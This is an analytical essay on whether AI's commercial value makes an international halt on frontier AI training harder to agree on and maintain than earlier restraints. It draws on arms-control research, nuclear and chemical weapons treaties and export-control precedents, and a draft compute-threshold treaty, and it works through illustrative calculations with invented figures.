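# Civilian economic value as an obstacle to halting AI development: the nuclear, chemical and export-control precedents

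## What is being asked, and how civilian use enters an arms agreement

A capability-triggered halt is a proposed kind of international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). States that join would stop training AI systems beyond a stated level once some system shows a particular dangerous ability, called the trigger capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. They would resume after a fixed time or when an agreed condition holds. Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of computation over data, and regulators can count the total number of arithmetic operations, called the training compute. The halt would mostly affect frontier models, the most capable ones in existence at the time.

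A state that accepted such a halt would lose some military advantage, as well as income and growth. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and the models that interest militaries are often ones that banks and software firms pay for. People disagree about whether this civilian cost makes an AI halt harder to agree on and maintain than earlier restraints on weapons, largely because they have different civilian costs in mind.

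### Proposals for a halt

An early version of the trigger idea, proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, applied to companies. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development. Other developers would then be notified and pause related work. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a version for governments, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would pause AI when AI safety institutes, the specialist bodies that assess models, judge that the risks, including loss of control over AI systems, have become unacceptable.

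Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would not wait for a trigger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while people keep the AI applications they already have. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opposes waiting because, it says, nobody knows where the point of no return lies. It adds that the halt might have to last for decades.

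*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several other places to draw the line: freezing every company where it stands, letting the laggards catch up with the leader and then freezing, forbidding progress past a dangerous-capability threshold, or capping the chips one owner may hold or the compute that may go into one training run. Governments need not choose yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest that governments could build the capacity for a coordinated halt in advance. The choice of line affects how much civilian value is lost, because a threshold above today's frontier would allow some improvements that a freeze now would rule out.

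### Military value, the usual explanation

The usual explanation for failed restraint on weapons is that the weapons were too useful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, mocks academics who write as if hostile opponents would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book on arms control is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. A milder version of this view goes back to Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern arms control theory. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes adversaries as weighing the shared benefits of cooperation against each side's wish for the best position it can get.

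This explanation is clearly partly right, but it is incomplete, because states do sometimes limit weapons they value, even while they distrust one another. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* looks beyond the US-Russian record and finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. The explanation also doesn't easily account for states failing to agree on limits to an expensive or destabilising weapon when both sides would gain from them. Something besides military advantage must sometimes prevent agreement.

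### A condition for joining

Civilian value is one candidate. The term covers everything a technology yields outside military use: income, growth, welfare. What a state loses by joining an agreement, though, is only the part the agreement takes away, the forgone value. A simple condition keeps the pieces apart. A state joins if

H > M + C + R

where H is the harm it expects the agreement to avert, M the military value it forgoes, C the civilian value it forgoes, and R the cost of what inspection reveals to others.

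The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the condition, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. A state expects AI in all its civilian uses to be worth 1,000 over the years a halt would last. It thinks the halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe costing 5,000 by five percentage points, so H is 250. It would give up military advantage worth 100, and inspectors would learn things worth 30 to its rivals. The state can therefore forgo up to 120 in civilian value and still join. If the halt leaves today's models running and the state loses only the improvement new models would have brought, worth 60, the right-hand side comes to 190 and the state joins. If the agreement also switches off existing models, C rises to the full 1,000 and the state stays out.

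If the total were ten times larger but the forgone part stayed at 60, the state would still join. The total is not in the condition, so "AI is worth trillions" doesn't by itself show that a halt is unaffordable. The state would still refuse to give up a technology that earns very little today if the next version would bring in 200, since 100 + 200 + 30 is well over 250. Even with no military rivalry (M = 0), the state would refuse on civilian grounds alone if C were 260.

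The condition assumes that governments calculate somewhat more carefully than they do, and its terms depend on one another. If a state suspects that its rival will keep training in secret, H falls, because the halt averts less, and M rises. Better inspection counteracts both changes but increases R. A carve-out, a clause that keeps specified civilian activities lawful under a prohibition, lowers C but also raises R, because inspectors have to look harder for cheating hidden behind the lawful activity.

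Coe and Vaynman (2019) mention this last trade in a footnote in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* about the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell an army lorry from a commercial one, and ordinary espionage might have been enough to monitor compliance. But the powers would have lost the whole civilian value of motor transport, and Coe and Vaynman note that the deal is not viable if that value is too high. Their model leaves out this possibility, which they say needs further research.

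### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals who would end up equally matched anyway don't agree on that result and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. They argue that such agreements are hard to reach because inspections good enough to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons are often good enough to help someone attack the base. They think the fear that the other side will cheat is an incomplete explanation, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

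In the model one state may arm in secret and the other watches. A deal deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what a cheater stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates, or the value left after each side receives what it would get if the deal collapsed. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the secret programme succeeds (probability λ) and becomes obvious, or because it fails and monitoring catches it (probability τ). The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from facing a conflict newly armed (W) rather than as a punished cheater (V), weighted by the chance of success, minus the cost k of trying. The factor δ is the weight on the future. There is therefore a minimum τ below which no deal holds.

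Transparency also has a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible if and only if the minimum transparency needed to deter cheating is below that maximum. If transparency did not threaten security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because monitoring could be improved until it deterred cheating.

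That last result depends on S being positive, and a civilian term would enter through S. Coe and Vaynman count only the saved costs of arming and conflict. If the agreement also destroys civilian income every year, S shrinks by that amount, and once S reaches zero, even perfect inspection cannot make the agreement work. This extension is not in their paper, but it follows from how they define S, and it means that C and R are two separate reasons an agreement can fail.

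Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which they attribute to the regime's concern for its own survival. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from commercial to military production and Britain refused inspectors who might have discovered how small its own military stocks were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of intermediate-range missiles,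 then realised that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators concluded the 1987 treaty after finding narrower procedures.

Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the tension: trusted third-party inspectors, better sensors for monitoring from outside, and open societies, which have fewer secrets for an inspector to come across.

### Distinguishability and integration

The aircraft and the battleship suggest that how bad the problem gets depends partly on the technology itself. In 2023 two political scientists, Vaynman and Volpe, developed this idea into a theory in *Dual Use Deception*. They point out that almost everything is dual use to some degree, and that every modern arms control deal limits something with a civilian use, so being dual use explains little by itself. They split dual use into two dimensions.

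Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell civilian from military use. It depends on four attributes: whether the civilian and military versions look physically different, whether they follow different development paths, whether users deploy them in different patterns, and how long conversion takes. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. When integration is high, monitoring discloses more because inspectors see many things besides what they came to inspect. In this theory, governments care most about protecting military secrets, and nearly as much about trade secrets.

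Each dimension can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Technology | Where the difficulty lies | Prediction | Examples in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | Hardly anywhere | Best prospects | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | Detecting cheating | Modest prospects: narrow limits with intrusive inspection | Nuclear and chemical technology |
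| Easy to distinguish, high integration | Exposing secrets | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | Both at once | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles |

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapons platform. No accepted list exists, so they compiled one from the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's catalogue of military revolutions, economists' lists of technologies and the US government's lists of critical technologies, and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, online appendix). They left out components, enabling technologies, logistics and means of production, which left 24 technologies.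 They split those that changed character over time into periods, for 29 episodes in all. For each, they wrote a case study, scored the attributes from a codebook, rated military and civilian integration separately, and searched negotiating records for signs that detection or disclosure had concerned the parties.

The paper grades 23 episodes as strongly supporting its own theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. Four of the five episodes in the dead zone produced no agreement. The fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification and which the Soviet Union violated. All sixteen episodes with easily distinguished, highly integrated technology ended in some limits, though victors imposed three of those on defeated powers.

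These high scores are somewhat suspect, because the same two people built the theory, coded the attributes and graded the fit. Technologies whose attributes changed over time provide more persuasive evidence. In 1964 Soviet space launchers and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, the United States wanted inspections of both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, the space launchers had become larger and visibly different, and the two sides agreed to limits without inspectors. Satellites changed in the opposite direction. As they took on more military and commercial jobs, and as spacecraft became able to dock with one another, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons collapsed over verification. This evidence is also open to doubt, because two papers that share an author, Vaynman, explain the success of the 1970s missile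 talks differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say that the change in the rockets mattered and spy satellites had little to do with it.

The chemical and biological cases are harder for the theory to explain. Since 1953 both technologies have had the same scores: hard to distinguish, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet chemical technology falls in the zone of modest prospects and biological technology in the dead zone. The appendix attributes the difference to their industries. Chemical manufacturing was mature and heavily regulated, with few secrets left to steal, and governments persuaded it to accept inspectors. Biotechnology firms had new discoveries to protect and fought inspection hard. This explanation is sensible, but it comes from the history rather than the two scores. For a technology with a huge civilian industry,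 the theory therefore also needs to account for how many secrets that industry has to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe hold other influences constant, such as the balance of power and domestic politics, and ask how technology affects the outcome. They don't claim that technology settles it. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, examines domestic politics. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

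They expect efforts to control AI, however, to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and AI will run through both economies and armed forces. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. Their view of AI is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies do not include AI or the two most similar to it, semiconductors and high-performance computers. The appendix gives those two the dead-zone scores but excludes them, partly because states had so little reason to limit them that their absence from treaties would prove nothing.

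The prediction also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a halt on training beyond a stated level would bind civilian and military developers alike. An inspector would not have to find out who wants the model, but would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. That may be easier, or it may be hard in a different way. Scher (2025), who favours a treaty, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to separate benign from dangerous AI work. The theory also does not cover C, because integration measures how much an inspector would see, and a state with very little to hide could still refuse to give up the income.

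### The three regimes

Three sets of rules provide most of the precedents.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them. It allows civilian nuclear power under safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, because much of the equipment there can make either weapons or ordinary chemicals. The industry's products are worth $3–4 trillion a year.

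Export controls are national licensing rules on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Supplier states often coordinate them through groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1974) and the Australia Group (1985), which covers chemical and biological materials. These controls restrict the seller, who keeps the technology but gives up some customers.

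## The view that AI's commercial value makes a halt harder than any weapons ban

Some writers on AI think the nuclear, chemical and export-control precedents won't carry over, because nobody has yet had to hold back something so profitable. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, puts it bluntly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage.

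The argument has five premises, and different people hold different ones.

1. Weapons treaties banned objects of little civilian use, whereas one AI training run yields both the product and the danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, describes the value of nuclear weapons as purely military and AI's civilian and military sides as inseparable. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones.
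2. Private firms lead the field and can collect the gains within months. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that firms built in 2023, against two that governments built. Amodei puts the money at "literally trillions of dollars per year".
3. AI's value rises continuously with capability, so there is no natural stopping line like the one between having a bomb and not having one. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University make this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).
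4. The abilities that would trigger a halt, such as automated research or skilled hacking, are also the ones customers pay most for, so the halt would fall due when it costs most. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supply part of this when they write that large general-purpose models contain security-relevant capabilities "by default". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, supply another part. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they argue that AI which does entire jobs will be worth far more than AI which helps people do them.
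5. Software is cheap to copy, so anyone who abstains loses the market to others. Horowitz and Kahn stress the copying. Amodei stresses the competition: if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".

Only some of this view's premises concern civilian value. We can identify them by supposing that every state joined a halt and that inspectors caught all cheating.

| Premise | Mainly concerns | What would remain if everyone joined and nobody could cheat |
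|---|---|---|
| One run makes product and danger | Civilian value, and verification too | Firms and users would still lose the new models |
| Firms collect quickly | Civilian value, through domestic politics | Firms would still lobby against the halt |
| No natural stopping line | Bargaining over terms | States would still argue about where to stop |
| Triggers are valuable abilities | Civilian and military value | The civilian cost would still be high at the trigger |
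| Copying is cheap | Rivalry and verification | Very little |

### Product and danger from one run

The claim that earlier treaties restricted things with little commercial value is true of the weapons but much less true of the technologies behind them. Nerve-gas shells have no civilian market, but the chemical industry is enormous. Klyman and Piliero also separate civilian from military nuclear technology too sharply. They say reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, has no peaceful purpose, but some countries use it to make more reactor fuel.

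*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest treatment of AI as a general-purpose technology. It describes sceptics who think that such a technology, developed mostly by civilians, will be exceptionally hard to control. Scharre and Lamberth accept much of this. They write that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a submarine or a blinding laser. Because it spreads so widely, many actors would have to comply with any agreement. "No AI" is also less clear than "no gas", since people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "no industrialization". It is unclear whether such a rule would have stopped civilian railways from carrying troops or ordinary factories from making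 weapons.

Yet states of that period did restrict particular industrial products, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets. Some of those rules failed, and Scharre and Lamberth trace the failures to how the weapons worked in war. Maritime law, for example, required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by even lightly armed ships. The rules did not need to limit civilian use, so civilian value did not cause them to fail.

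A training halt can't rely on that, because it would stop the commercial developer along with the army. But Scharre and Lamberth's industrial comparison makes a halt sound more drastic than it has to be. A halt that leaves existing models running is closer to a rule against building more powerful engines than to a rule against engines. The premise is therefore only partly right. A training halt must take away some civilian value, but we can't infer how much from the fact that the same training run produces both the product and the danger.

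### Firms and quick returns

Private companies lead AI development, so they would lose money from a halt. Amodei says that even the simplest measures are hard to adopt because of "the political economy inherent in AI", citing chip export controls and modest regulation, which American policymakers have largely rejected. He adds that data centres now account for a substantial share of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the technology companies' financial ones.

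The condition for joining, H > M + C + R, leaves this out, because it treats a dollar of lost income like a dollar of avoided harm. Suppose instead that the government gives weight w to civilian losses:

H > M + wC + R

With the values from the previous section's invented example (H = 250, M = 100, R = 30, C = 60), the state joins as long as w is below 2. If lobbying leads the government to weigh each lost dollar as more than two, it refuses a halt that would have left the country better off. Concentrated commercial interests can therefore block an agreement even when the forgone value is modest.

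Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming gains. They concede that human cloning looks like a technology people chose to forgo, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Their argument is plausible for a permanent ban. Quick returns are less of an obstacle to a temporary halt, because a firm that earns money soon after training a model can also start earning again soon after the halt ends.

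Private leadership in AI also means that governments have only a few companies to deal with. Lamberth and Scharre observed in 2023 that the rising cost of training was concentrating the most advanced work in a handful of rich companies, which have to obey national law. Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which it could do only by disabling them for everyone. This is good evidence that a model's dangers are hard to separate from the product. It is also evidence that a government can impose a commercial loss when it wants to, although switching off one company's models is a much smaller act than stopping an industry from training new ones.

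### No natural stopping line

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a nuclear weapon has binary value because even an old and crude one changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like aircraft carriers or combustion engines, whose usefulness depends on how well they perform. Klyman and Piliero similarly write that AI's advantages, unlike those of nuclear weapons, "don't plateau". Negotiators would therefore have no obvious place to set a limit, and whichever side expected to gain from a slightly higher one would ask for it.

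This makes a halt harder to define, but states have set limits on continuous quantities before. The naval powers of the 1920s capped battleships by tonnage. Washington and Moscow later agreed on complicated limits for missiles. Lamberth and Scharre think this was easier because there were only two parties and the rules applied only in peacetime. A cap on training compute would be a similar limit.

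A cap on compute would be less stable than a cap on tonnage. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer at the cap could after three years match a model that would once have needed 16 times as much compute. Progress might slow during a halt, and image recognition is only one field, but governments would probably have to keep lowering the cap and renegotiate it each time.

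Continuous value also makes a halt easier in one respect. If the value of AI rises smoothly, a short halt slightly below the next level would forgo only a little extra income. It is therefore hard to claim both that AI has no important thresholds and that a brief halt would cost a fortune. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be such a threshold because it could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many supporters of a halt are worried about precisely that case. If they are right, a threshold does exist, and the military value of crossing it first would be very large.

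### When the halt would fall due

The capabilities that would trigger a halt overlap with valuable products to different degrees. Automated research overlaps almost completely. A model that can do an AI researcher's job might improve its successors faster than anyone can check them, and companies would pay a great deal for the same labour. Hacking is similar, since security teams and attackers both want to find flaws in software.

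Chemical and biological weapons are different because a developer loses little income by training its model to refuse requests for help with them. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps scientists synthesise drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. But almost nobody pays for help making neurotoxins. The problem here is technical. Klyman and Piliero say that people can cheaply remove these refusals by training a model further on dangerous data.

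Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil give a more general reason to expect overlap. They compare a person using a vacuum cleaner to a robot that cleans alone. The person has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. If most of the money comes from removing the human from the job, customers will pay for the same independence that makes people worry about losing control of AI.

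A halt on training leaves existing models with the abilities they already have, so it doesn't follow directly that the halt would come at the worst time. Unless the agreement also withdraws the model that set off the alarm, customers keep the capability that triggered the halt and lose the improvements that would have come next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better models would double AI's annual value every year, starting from 100. A one-year halt today holds the figure at 100 instead of letting it reach 200. The same halt two years later holds it at 400 instead of 800, so it costs four times as much. On this assumption the premise is right, and waiting for a trigger makes the halt more expensive.

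The trigger also changes how much harm the government thinks a halt would avoid. The earlier example assumed that a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. If a frightening demonstration persuades the government that the cut would be twenty points, H rises from 250 to 1,000, also a fourfold increase. A high civilian cost at the trigger therefore doesn't prove that the state would refuse to halt. M, the military value, may decide the outcome, because a model that can break into foreign networks is a weapon as well as a product. For hacking in particular, I expect generals would resist a halt at least as strongly as shareholders.

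### Copying and rivals

Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce enough for suppliers to withhold. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn think Chinese firms can catch up in time. Trained models are even harder to contain, because they are software and companies profit by spreading them. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize cite older controls that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects its determinism and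 argues that people can still influence which technologies come first.

These cases mostly show what happens when one party holds back and others don't. If everyone stops, no one loses customers to a competitor that kept going. Copying also spreads models that already exist, but a training halt can work without preventing that. Lamberth and Scharre report that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, early generators of text and images, appeared after 14 and 15 months. They still regard training as the best point of control, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

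Copying may even help a leader who pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less to pick up, so the paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. Two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. That becomes harder as compute grows, because a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last just under 19 months. If both rivals also do matching safety research that the other can verify, the limit rises to about 25 and a half months, while halving the cost of monitoring raises it to almost 32. These figures depend on the chosen parameters and aren't forecasts, but the limit rises substantially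 when only the cost of monitoring falls and AI stays just as lucrative.

Amir bases his pessimism about conditional halts almost entirely on rivalry. He argues that Washington wouldn't accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and that Beijing wouldn't pause while American firms were ahead. Amodei doubts that authoritarian countries would stop, and he cites AI's economic value, its military value and the lack of enforcement without separating them. These obstacles call for different remedies. Better monitoring would help with enforcement and some of the military worry, but it would not replace lost income.

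### Is AI really the harder case?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* attempts to measure how much harder AI is to restrain. It rates each problem on five conditions: how many actors there are, how much they harm one another, how strongly each gains by not cooperating, how much everyone loses as a result, and how hard enforcement is. A low rating counts as 10, and the higher ones as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The index is their geometric mean:

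ι = (I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅)^(1/5)

On the paper's index, nuclear rivalry scores 1,000 and AI at or beyond human level scores 3,981, about four times as high, though the paper describes AI's difficulty as orders of magnitude greater than that of other severe cases. Much of the gap comes from the number of actors. If AI had as few as nuclear rivalry does, its score would fall to about 1,585. Civilian value isn't one of the index's five conditions and can affect the score only through them, so the index gives little support to the claim that commercial value is what makes AI harder to halt.

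Another reply is that governments have accepted restraints on a technology they expected to be very valuable. Nuclear power looked indispensable to many of them when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Horowitz and Kahn point out that it now supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, but the governments that signed in 1968 couldn't have known that and had to decide based on the value they expected. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because the treaty let them keep civilian nuclear power under safeguards, so they gave up much less than the total value they hoped for.

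Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and they point out that many countries developed them despite international efforts to prevent it. But most countries have never developed them, which is evidence against the idea that no country can forgo an overwhelming advantage.

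The point about substitutes applies to AI too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists AI as having none. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a training halt takes away only models that nobody has built yet. The closest substitute for next year's model is this year's, so how much civilians would lose from a halt depends on how much better next year's model would have been.

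## The view that a halt can leave most civilian use in place

Supporters of a halt answer the commercial argument by distinguishing between using AI models and developing more capable ones. Banks, hospitals and software firms make money from models that already exist, while the worst dangers mostly come from models that nobody has built yet. A treaty could therefore stop development and let everyone keep using the models they have.

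The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI works this idea out in fifteen articles with commentary.

### What the draft bans and allows

The draft sorts training runs by their compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and treats new models differently from models that predate the agreement.

| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
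| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

A developer who needs approval must report the training run before starting it, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model as it develops and can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

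Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the computation used in training, and set the limit slightly below the 2025 frontier to leave a margin for error. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it would exceed the limit.

A second rule requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. At realistic efficiency, they need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical. Companies keep ownership of their chips, and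 large data centres stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Companies may keep running existing models inside the monitored facilities, and the commentary gives current versions of ChatGPT as an example. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments could not recall the many that are already public, but they could prevent anyone from improving them much.

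The draft also restricts research that would improve AI chips or training methods for general-purpose AI, or let people train models across scattered sites. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, provided the work doesn't advance general abilities.

Civilians' remaining freedom depends on the research rules, even though these seem to be the most intrusive part. Without them, better algorithms could erode the caps even faster than the ImageNet figures suggest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what one of 10^24 achieves today, and inspectors would eventually be monitoring home computers.

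The technical body may also make exceptions to the compute limits by authorising runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though the United States and China can each veto an exception.

### Three firms under the draft

Suppose that the agreement takes effect and three firms ask whether they may carry on.

The first firm may keep running its chatbot on a model it trained earlier with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its data centre goes on the register, and inspectors check that the firm uses the chips to serve customers rather than to train a new model. The firm can adjust the existing model with up to 10^23 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the original run, but it needs approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP. It can also write better prompts, because under the draft, changes that leave the model's parameters alone are not training.

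The second firm trains a small model to read X-rays, using 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in just over two days, and the firm does not need permission. If a later version takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the firm will have to report it and show inspectors its code and data, although the technical body could adopt a presumption in favour of medical projects.

The third example is a start-up that wants to repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. It would not be allowed to, because the run would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. The run would take less than five days on 10,000 H100s, and about eight years on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. The start-up could still download DeepSeek-R1, which is public, and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the original compute.

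So two of the three continue, and the one that stops had no product yet. The result is uneven, though, because the first firm keeps a model more than ten times as large, measured in compute, as the one the start-up may not build. Established companies would lose their next models but would also be protected from new competitors, which might soften their opposition. Newcomers, and countries without a large model of their own, would have more reason to object.

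### The nuclear and chemical models

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article of their proposed agreement. The preamble follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. The rule on chips follows the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Private companies can evidently operate under permanent inspection, since the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

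The Chemical Weapons Convention is the model for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where another state suspects cheating. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the convention, which shows how a treaty can reach private firms. The draft cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for its limits on research. That act made information about nuclear weapons and nuclear power secret by default, but Congress loosened the rule in 1954 so that companies could use some of the information to build a civilian industry.

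As Scher and colleagues say, these precedents show that a mechanism is politically and practically possible, not that it will work for AI. The nuclear and chemical precedents also support keeping an industry running under inspection much better than they support the hardest part of a halt, which is stopping the industry's product from improving. An inspector at a reactor or a chemical plant checks what the operator does with the material, and doesn't generally stop the operator from designing a better plant. The numerical caps in the commentary, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests and the tonnage limits on warships, applied to weapons. The commentary's closest parallel to halting a commercial product is the Montreal Protocol, which it mentions only briefly and after which Congress banned ozone-depleting substances.

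### Costs that the draft's supporters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspection could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse the powers the agreement creates. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, compares a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It lists "slow AI benefits" among the drawbacks of a halt and fast economic benefit among the advantages of light regulation. Neither document gives a figure for the loss.

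Scher and colleagues rejected a safer design, in which governments would destroy existing chips and shut the chip factories, because people would lose all civilian use of the chips. Under that design, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene.

However, some clauses could restrict use as well as progress. The two governing powers may cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. If demand for today's models grew quickly, the cap would limit how much customers could use them, even though the models remained lawful. The ban on designing more efficient chips would have a similar effect, because better hardware would no longer reduce the cost of running a model.

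The timing of a halt could matter even more. The draft can leave existing models running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control its use too. If governments wait for a dangerous capability to appear before halting development, they might have to withdraw or restrict the model that has it, and civilians would lose something they already use. Halting earlier keeps more of today's civilian use in place, but governments would have to act on weaker evidence of harm.

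### The same limit with a higher civilian cost

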